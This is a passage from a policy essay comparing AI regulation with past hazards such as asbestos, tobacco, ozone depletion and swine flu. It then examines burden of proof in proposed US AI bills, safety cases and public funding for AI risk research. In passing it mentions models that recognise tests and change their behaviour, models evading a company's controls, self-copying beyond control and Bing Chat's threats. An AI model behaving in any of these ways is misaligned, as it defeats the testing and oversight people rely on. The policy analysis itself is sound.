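The other three false alarms were a 1977 US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow American approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that came back but did much less damage than expected.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that critics of precaution have chosen most of their examples badly. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out the most common complaint about regulation, that it costs too much for the risk it removes. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although a federal research programme found most forests unharmed.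 That classification doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost. Hansen and Tickner accept that judgments of what is excessive are subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

So nobody has a usable error rate for either mistake. The cases are more informative about how delay happens and what early action costs.

| Hazard | First warning | Strong evidence | Government action |
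|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955–64 for cancer | 1931 dust rules, 1999 UK ban |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1964 | 1966 packet warnings, 1971 end of broadcast advertising |
| Ozone | 1974 | 1987–88 | 1978 US aerosol ban, 1987 treaty |
| Swine flu (US) | January 1976 | Never came | March 1976 vaccination decision |

### Asbestos and tobacco

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs, who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the man's claim or examined the other workers at the factory, and that the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

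British factory officials reviewed asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers. Unlike the officials, the insurers would have had to pay claims if they underestimated the danger.

In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in 66 percent of asbestos workers with twenty or more years in the industry. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Turner's directors, who had commissioned the study, tried to stop its publication. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that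 can follow a few months' exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain banned asbestos in 1999.

A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but the delay clearly caused many deaths. Respectable opinion at the time held that restricting asbestos would do more harm than using it. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger, although American oil refineries had been using a substitute for insulation since the 1940s.

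Regulating tobacco took less time. Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a large study linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and American researchers published another that year. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Cigarettes stayed on sale, so even strong evidence led mostly to warnings and advertising restrictions.

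### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1978, before anyone had observed this damage, the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985 and blamed CFCs, but they had no proof of causation, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Two rival explanations, one based on air currents and the other on the solar cycle, were still credible, according to a history on the climate scientists' site RealClimate. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission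 signed the Montreal Protocol anyway. Research flights over Antarctica that season supplied the definitive evidence, and in March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the hole.

Some of the evidence available before the treaty was wrong. Satellite data had seemed to show ozone falling by about 1 percent a year worldwide, but the panel traced that figure to bad assumptions about how the instrument was wearing out. The true loss over much of the Northern Hemisphere was 1.7 to 3 percent in seventeen years, and the winter loss was larger than the models had predicted.

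The monitoring had also failed in the opposite direction. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed very low satellite ozone readings over Antarctica and checked them against data from the South Pole station, which showed normal levels because the station had been using the wrong channels on its instrument. Governments that rely on monitoring to decide when to act should expect both kinds of fault.

Early action on CFCs was easier to justify because it was fairly cheap and easy to revise. Substitutes for aerosols cost less than CFCs. For other uses, an expert team convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that replacements would cost three to five times as much to make, but CFCs sold for under two dollars a kilogram. The Montreal Protocol started by freezing consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Halting worldwide loss of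 ozone shield*, with cuts to follow. Governments later set up scientific and technical panels to advise them, amended the treaty five times and tightened its schedules six times. By 2017 they had phased out 99 percent of the controlled substances.

Supporters of early AI rules can fairly cite the Montreal Protocol as a case where governments acted on a good theory and kept studying the problem. It is a weaker precedent for stopping a frontier model, because people could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, but no one has a substitute that does everything a powerful model does except the dangerous part. Safeguards that block particular uses are the closest equivalent, but they don't remove the underlying ability.

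### Swine flu: a vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Every new strain known until then had caused a major epidemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal came. The director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) thought distribution would take too long, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks. Stockpiling was the evidence-first option, and its value depended on how quickly the government could distribute the vaccine. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed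 only minor symptoms. The programme's scientists knew of this result and went ahead with the programme.

About 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the rate was much higher among vaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and the epidemic never arrived.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and a rough calculation supports them. Vaccination, settlements and legal costs came to roughly $225 million. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of a similar economic loss, a chance of about 6 percent that such a pandemic would occur would have been enough to justify the programme's cost. This calculation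 leaves out the lives the vaccine might have saved and any suffering it caused that the settlements did not cover.

The false alarm lasted less than a year because the flu season showed it was false. Regulators who were wrong about asbestos took decades to find out. Hansen and Tickner suggest that needless rules generally do shorter-lived damage because people notice them quickly, but food irradiation doesn't fit this pattern well. After concerns arose in the late 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses until the 1980s.

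### The deny-and-delay pattern

Historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the same tactics, and some of the same people, appeared in American disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Industries and their allies promoted selected research to cast doubt on a danger, then cited that doubt as a reason not to regulate yet.

Casper and colleagues apply this history to AI by presenting three quotations without attribution and inviting readers to guess which one concerns AI. In one, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965 urged Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from the 2024 letter to Newsom in which Lofgren and other members of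 Congress granted that AI's risks might justify precaution but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

The exercise is effective but proves little, because people who say that evidence is weak use much the same words whether or not they are right. The cancer doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report, so his demand for evidence had largely been met. Lofgren was writing about mass casualties that had not happened, and she supported parts of the bill. Not every call for delay comes from an interested party. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames both companies that fear short-term costs and scientists who want very strong proof of harm.

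Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while helping its campaign of denial and later turned against it. "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay," he wrote. The response to ozone depletion is a counterexample, because scientists sought proof while diplomats negotiated, and each helped the other.

### What AI companies would have to know

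Researchers measured the harm from asbestos and tobacco by counting the sick and the dead, and companies worked to hide or discredit the results. No catastrophic loss of control over AI has occurred, so companies have no such counts to hide. When a company calls this risk uncertain, many independent scientists agree.

Hiscott (2025) compares AI with tobacco at length in *Smokescreen*, but she concedes another difference between them, which is that some leaders of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their products. Her cynical explanation is that this makes them look like the only people able to solve the problem and so gives them influence over their own regulation. She may be right, but that would be a different wrong from hiding the dangers, and a legislature would need a different remedy.

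The cases would be alike if a company knew something about the danger that contradicted what it told legislators. For example, it might have unpublished trials showing that its model helps novices make a pathogen, while its lobbyists call that risk theoretical. It might have records of models evading its controls, or have ended a research project because of what it was finding. Internal forecasts of danger far above the company's public ones would also count, but less, because a forecast is only an opinion.

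The public record on AI developers is mixed. Microsoft never issued a public report on Bing Chat's threats, but several developers have published tests showing that their models increasingly help novices with dangerous weapons, the kind of result Turner's directors tried to bury. No damning document has surfaced so far, but that is only mildly reassuring. Gee and Greenberg note that asbestos compensation trials often exposed the gap between what companies said and what they did, and by then the victims were already ill. To find out whether the tobacco comparison holds, a legislature needs some way to see internal test results before people are harmed and sue.

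### Where the comparison fails

Historians find hazards by starting from the damage, so they rarely write about warnings that were ignored and turned out to be wrong. The harm from too much caution is also harder to see. Critics argue that American fear of nuclear reactors after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities were already cancelling reactor orders for economic reasons. Even if the critics are right, the people harmed by the extra coal smoke would not be counted as victims of over-regulation, whereas mesothelioma patients have a diagnosis, and sometimes a lawsuit, linking their illness to asbestos.

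The biggest difference between asbestos and AI is speed. Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, and factories became less dusty in the meantime. When researchers proved that the old conditions had been deadly, the industry could answer that conditions had improved, and no one could test that claim for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI has a similar gap, since a careful study of one model may appear after its developer has released a stronger one. Old asbestos studies tended to overstate the current danger because exposure was falling, but an old AI study that found little danger may understate it because models are becoming more capable.

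## Choosing who bears the burden of proof

When a developer wants to release a new model, the evidence about its dangers is usually incomplete, and some of it comes from tests of older models. If the evidence is inconclusive, the release goes ahead when the burden of proof is on the government to show that the model is dangerous, but not when it is on the developer to show that the model is safe enough.

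### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle treat missing evidence very differently. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This weak version doesn't settle who must prove what, and it allows a government to refuse a measure that costs too much. Few people in the AI dispute reject it, and Newsom accepted much the same idea even as he vetoed SB 1047.

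The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear it. On the strictest reading, nobody may begin a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

### How drug and reactor regulators reverse the burden

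American drug law moved to the strong form in two steps. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed about 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. When the Merrell company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence inadequate. Each refusal restarted the 60-day period, and she still had not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects.

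Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object, so keeping thalidomide off the American market depended on one reviewer's persistence. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval and has had to show in well-controlled studies that its drug works. Before testing a drug on people, it must submit its laboratory and animal data and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. After the trials it submits the results, and the FDA must refuse the drug if they are not sufficient to show that it is safe. The check before testing matters because Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for experimental use while its application was pending. A rule that covered only the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap, since companies use new models internally first.

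A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an analysis of the design, possible accidents and the systems that would contain them. The commission's staff and a separate committee of experts examine it. Opponents can ask for a hearing, where the applicant normally bears the burden of proof. Under the traditional procedure, the company needs a permit to build and then a licence to operate. The NRC requires "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public, rather than proof that an accident is impossible.

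The FDA and nuclear regulators know what counts as good evidence. The FDA has controlled trials, and nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

### From free release to a licence

Rules for frontier AI differ in how much a developer must show before going ahead. The least demanding let developers release what they like and hold them responsible for any harm afterwards. Disclosure duties, such as those in several state laws, require a little more. Stricter rules let the government block a model it finds dangerous. The strictest require a developer to get a licence, or a regulator's acceptance of a safety case, before training or releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

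OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. By autumn 2026, Congress was mostly considering proposals in the middle of the scale. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, launched in July. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

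Much of the bill is process regulation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The largest companies would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the department, to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk given their precautions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that an outside auditor would check only whether companies one tier down follow their own safety frameworks.

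The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Under the bill, a provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

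The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but it acts first and proves its case later. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, conducts the hearing, so the government also decides whether it has met that burden. A court can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, has almost the same threshold of harm but a very different procedure. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’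 approach*, 2026). The court would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing one.

Under FRONTIER, a model stays blocked while people argue about the evidence, whereas under Anthropic's draft it stays in use until the government persuades a judge. The draft addresses a real worry that an official who can shut down a product on a preliminary judgment, and then rule on the quality of the evidence, could use that power to punish a company. Judges already grant temporary restraining orders quickly on partial evidence, so Congress could provide an independent check without a long delay.

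### How much evidence is enough

The strength of evidence a law demands can matter as much as who has to supply it. Suppose that blocking a safe model does damage *B*, allowing a dangerous one does damage *L*, and the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If allowing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a model is a 50 percent chance that it is dangerous, which matches the usual standard of proof in American civil lawsuits. If allowing a dangerous model is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The civil standard would allow a model with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

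American courts have dealt with this problem before. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, which would also hear appeals under FRONTIER, upheld limits on lead in petrol without requiring proof that exhaust fumes had harmed anyone. The law covered emissions that "will endanger" health, and the court held that a danger is something less than a proven harm. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen, because the agency had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant but one in a billion would not.

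FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the harms above. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is still far off, and a fairly small probability might be enough. The bill sets no probability threshold, however, and a court could read "imminent" more strictly.

The bill also excludes information that people can get elsewhere in substantially similar form, which makes marginal risk part of the legal test. To justify an order over biological weapons, the Secretary would need some comparison between the model and existing sources, and the company facing the order is usually best placed to make that comparison.

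### Amodei's plan and its neighbours

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's draft by setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Lifland (2026) quotes and answers them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Amodei's principles, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside the company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined administrative process.

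"Unacceptable" is a lower bar than "imminent". Anthropic had made a similar request in June, when it called for legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Between those two public calls, the company was circulating a bill that would have made this authority hard to use. The bill is probably a better guide to what Anthropic would accept than its essays, though the company has promised to revise parts of it.

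Amodei's most unusual proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait applies without anyone having to prove anything, much as the FDA's 30-day wait applies to every new drug trial. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would like a longer wait. The FDA can use its 30 days well because companies hand over their data on the first day. An AI agency would need the same arrangement, or the wait would delay developers without producing evidence.

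| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | Victims show harm afterwards | The release goes ahead |
| Disclosure | The developer shows what it tested | The release goes ahead, and the developer may face a penalty |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act | The government orders first, then shows adequate evidence | The order lapses within 45 days |
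| Amodei's November plan | The government finds an unacceptable risk | The model still waits 60 to 90 days before helping to build a successor |
| Licence or safety case | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | No training or release |

Other proposals are close to FRONTIER. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with states free to set stricter rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department a similar power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something closer to a licence. Federal agencies would sort models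 into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

### Danger on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Under it, a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until someone shows that the drug is safe. But patients may die without the drug, and nobody has shown that withholding it is safe either. The principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one set of risks and forget the other. Likewise, holding back a powerful AI model might delay a cure or, as Amodei fears, let an authoritarian state build one first.

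Sunstein still wanted regulators to take catastrophes seriously, and he proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When regulators can't assign probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, they may choose the option with the least bad worst case, after considering its costs and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. The principle supports safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping people make pathogens, because such safeguards are fairly cheap and unlikely to cause a disaster. It gives no clear answer about a long national pause, because supporters and opponents each argue that the other side's choice risks catastrophe.

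Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), avoid paralysis by reserving strict precaution for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. Small probabilities of ruin accumulate when the risk is repeated, so a regulator could approve every model because its individual risk looked acceptable and still make ruin likely. If each release carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance that *n* releases lead to it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a release, that is about 10 percent after ten releases and 63 percent after a hundred.

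The arithmetic is sound, but *p* may fall as developers learn from each release, or rise as models become more capable. It is also unclear which dangers belong in the category. Taleb and his colleagues included genetically modified crops, mainly for fear of ecological damage. Farmers have grown these crops widely since the 1990s without anything like ruin, though that record can't rule out a rare disaster. An engineered epidemic and a model that copies itself beyond anyone's control fit the definition better because both could spread without further human help. For most other AI harms, the argument doesn't justify reversing the burden of proof.

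### Restriction and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences partly because they think that keeping powerful models in a few hands makes society more vulnerable. Defenders need the models too, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do. If everyone relies on a handful of approved systems, a flaw in one of them affects many people at once. And if a model leaked, a society that had counted on secrecy would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen the defences that attacks have to get past, such as email filters, software updates and the screening of DNA orders.

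This argument is strong for software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but weaker for pathogens. A vaccine can arrive too late even from a stockpile, as the swine flu planners feared in 1976, and defenders would have no stockpiled vaccine against an engineered epidemic. The argument also has little force against Amodei's waiting period, which restricts how a company uses a model in its own research and takes nothing from the public.

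A FRONTIER order can apply to particular people or uses, so the Secretary could block a model's general release while letting hospitals and security teams keep using it. Using the power this way would allow more time for the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### Who writes the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also found a cold reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

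The thresholds make it unlikely that big companies are asking for expensive rules here to drive out small rivals, which is the usual suspicion. Anthropic's June framework covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and FRONTIER reserves its heaviest duties for companies far above those levels. A more plausible worry is that the rules would favor one large company over another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it, and a general speed limit can protect the leader. The waiting period, however, would bind whichever company had the strongest model first.

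The October draft suggests a different kind of capture, in which a company asks for a rule too weak to bind it. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

FRONTIER addresses this by licensing verifiers, imposing rules on conflicts of interest and having the government's auditors report each year on the verifiers' independence. But it protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims prove wilful misconduct. The insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers had their own money at stake, whereas a verifier that underestimated a danger might lose its licence but would usually owe the victims nothing.

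### Whether a developer can prove safety

Even an honest developer may be unable to prove that a model is safe. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but testers may miss one because they prompted the model in the wrong way or because the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain legally required operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case and obtain the regulator's acceptance. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how a developer might build one for AI. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it will behave well even though it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops holding as models become more capable.

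A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The methods are less mature for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, concludes that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. A licensing agency that opened tomorrow would have to refuse almost everyone or accept weak paperwork. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, but for now it opposes making the pace of AI depend on safety cases. It prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research,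 which a regulator can check without judging how dangerous any model is.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substantive rules helps here, because the records and tests that process rules require could yield better methods. The distinction matches an old one in law, between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. A legislature can give these duties to different sides. It could require developers to run specified tests and hand over the results, leave the government with the duty to persuade a judge that a model is too dangerous, and let the judge count any missing test against the developer.

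FRONTIER shifts part of the burden of proof to companies. A company that fails to file its reports faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but a missing report is not in itself a ground for an emergency order. Kelsey had a stronger position with thalidomide because she had to prove only that Merrell had not yet done the work to show the drug was safe, not that it was harmful.

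## Paying for research on AI risk

Someone has to pay for the tests, whoever bears the burden of proof. Evidence-first policy gives governments much of the responsibility for paying, so its supporters should be able to point to government funding. They can point to very little such funding in the United States.

### What governments spend

The main American office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and by November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which it may spend up to $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations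 tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's 2026 budget at $11.0 million and the White House's request for 2027 at $28.0 million. Some of the increase would pay for promoting American AI abroad rather than for research on risk. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress had not settled the 2027 figures in November, and a stopgap funding law runs out on 11 December.

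The National Science Foundation pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. The Senate's 2027 bill would give it $8.8 billion, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists no separate sum for AI safety.

Britain spends more. Its science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the UK AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain the institute's existing work. The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

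In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million and put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million, spread over four years, would raise the institute's annual budget by half. Britain promised much of its funding for evidence only after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

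| Programme | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million | 2026 | One testing office | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI (US) | $28 million | 2027, White House request | Testing, and promotion of American AI | Gates and Szakal |
| NIST's AI work (US) | At least $55 million | 2026 | AI measurement, including CAISI | Federal Budget IQ |
| NSF (US) | $8.8 billion | 2027, Senate bill | The whole agency, in every science | Senate Appropriations Committee |
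| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million | 2025/26 | The whole institute | DSIT |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The same, before the October increase | DSIT |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Extra money for the institute | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million | Launched 2025 | Grants to outside researchers | Government Technology |
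| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | £100 million | Announced October 2026 | A new laboratory | Hürriyet Daily News |

Adding these figures together would give a misleading total. The Challenge Fund may come out of the AI Security Institute's budget, and CAISI's money is already included in NIST's. Some rows show requested or promised amounts that legislators can still change. Spending by an enforcement body such as the EU's AI Office is even harder to compare, because the same staff supervise companies and study risks.

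Britain's AI Security Institute is the fairest comparison for CAISI, since both exist mainly to test advanced models. Its £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's allocation.

### Private money

Philanthropists have sometimes spent more than the American government. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety in a single call for proposals. That is four times what CAISI receives in a year.

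Company spending is harder to establish because each developer decides what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and outsiders could not check how much of the promised computing power the team had used.

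All of these sums are tiny beside the cost of building AI. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $740 billion or so in capital spending for the year. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in about seven minutes. A testing office can study a model without building the data centre that trained it, so it doesn't need to match their spending, but it does have to compete with them for staff.

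### What supporters asked for

The scholars who coined the term "evidence-based AI policy" asked governments in 2024 to invest in research on risk. Casper and colleagues call this request nonspecific, and it did not include a sum for legislators to vote on.

The firmest request came from Obernolte, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for his separate bill to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year until 2032. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* that Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet tell how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

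Hardly anyone publicly opposes funding this research. House members asked appropriators for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. OpenAI has also lobbied for a larger CAISI budget. But the appropriation is still at most $10 million, while the White House has pledged $5 billion for using AI in federal science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

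The worked example of waiting gives a rough idea of what evidence could be worth. In it, making a study faster and more reliable was worth up to 40 percent of the cost of the rule. If a rule on frontier models cost companies $1 billion, that would be $400 million, or forty times CAISI's $10 million budget. The probabilities in the example were invented, but a government that expects AI rules to be expensive should be willing to spend much more than CAISI's budget to find out whether it needs them.

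More money alone would not be enough. Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Either way, legislators who are waiting for evidence can't use test results that the centre doesn't publish.

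### How funding shapes the evidence

When governments spend little, companies decide much of what researchers study. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

University researchers have ties to the same firms. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's methods. They looked up the funding and past jobs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. A large majority of those whose records they could trace had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

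The study counts a single award from years ago the same as a current salary, and its four elite universities don't represent every computer science department. It also doesn't test whether the money changed anyone's findings. It does show that a legislature looking for expert witnesses with no industry ties would have few to choose from at these universities.

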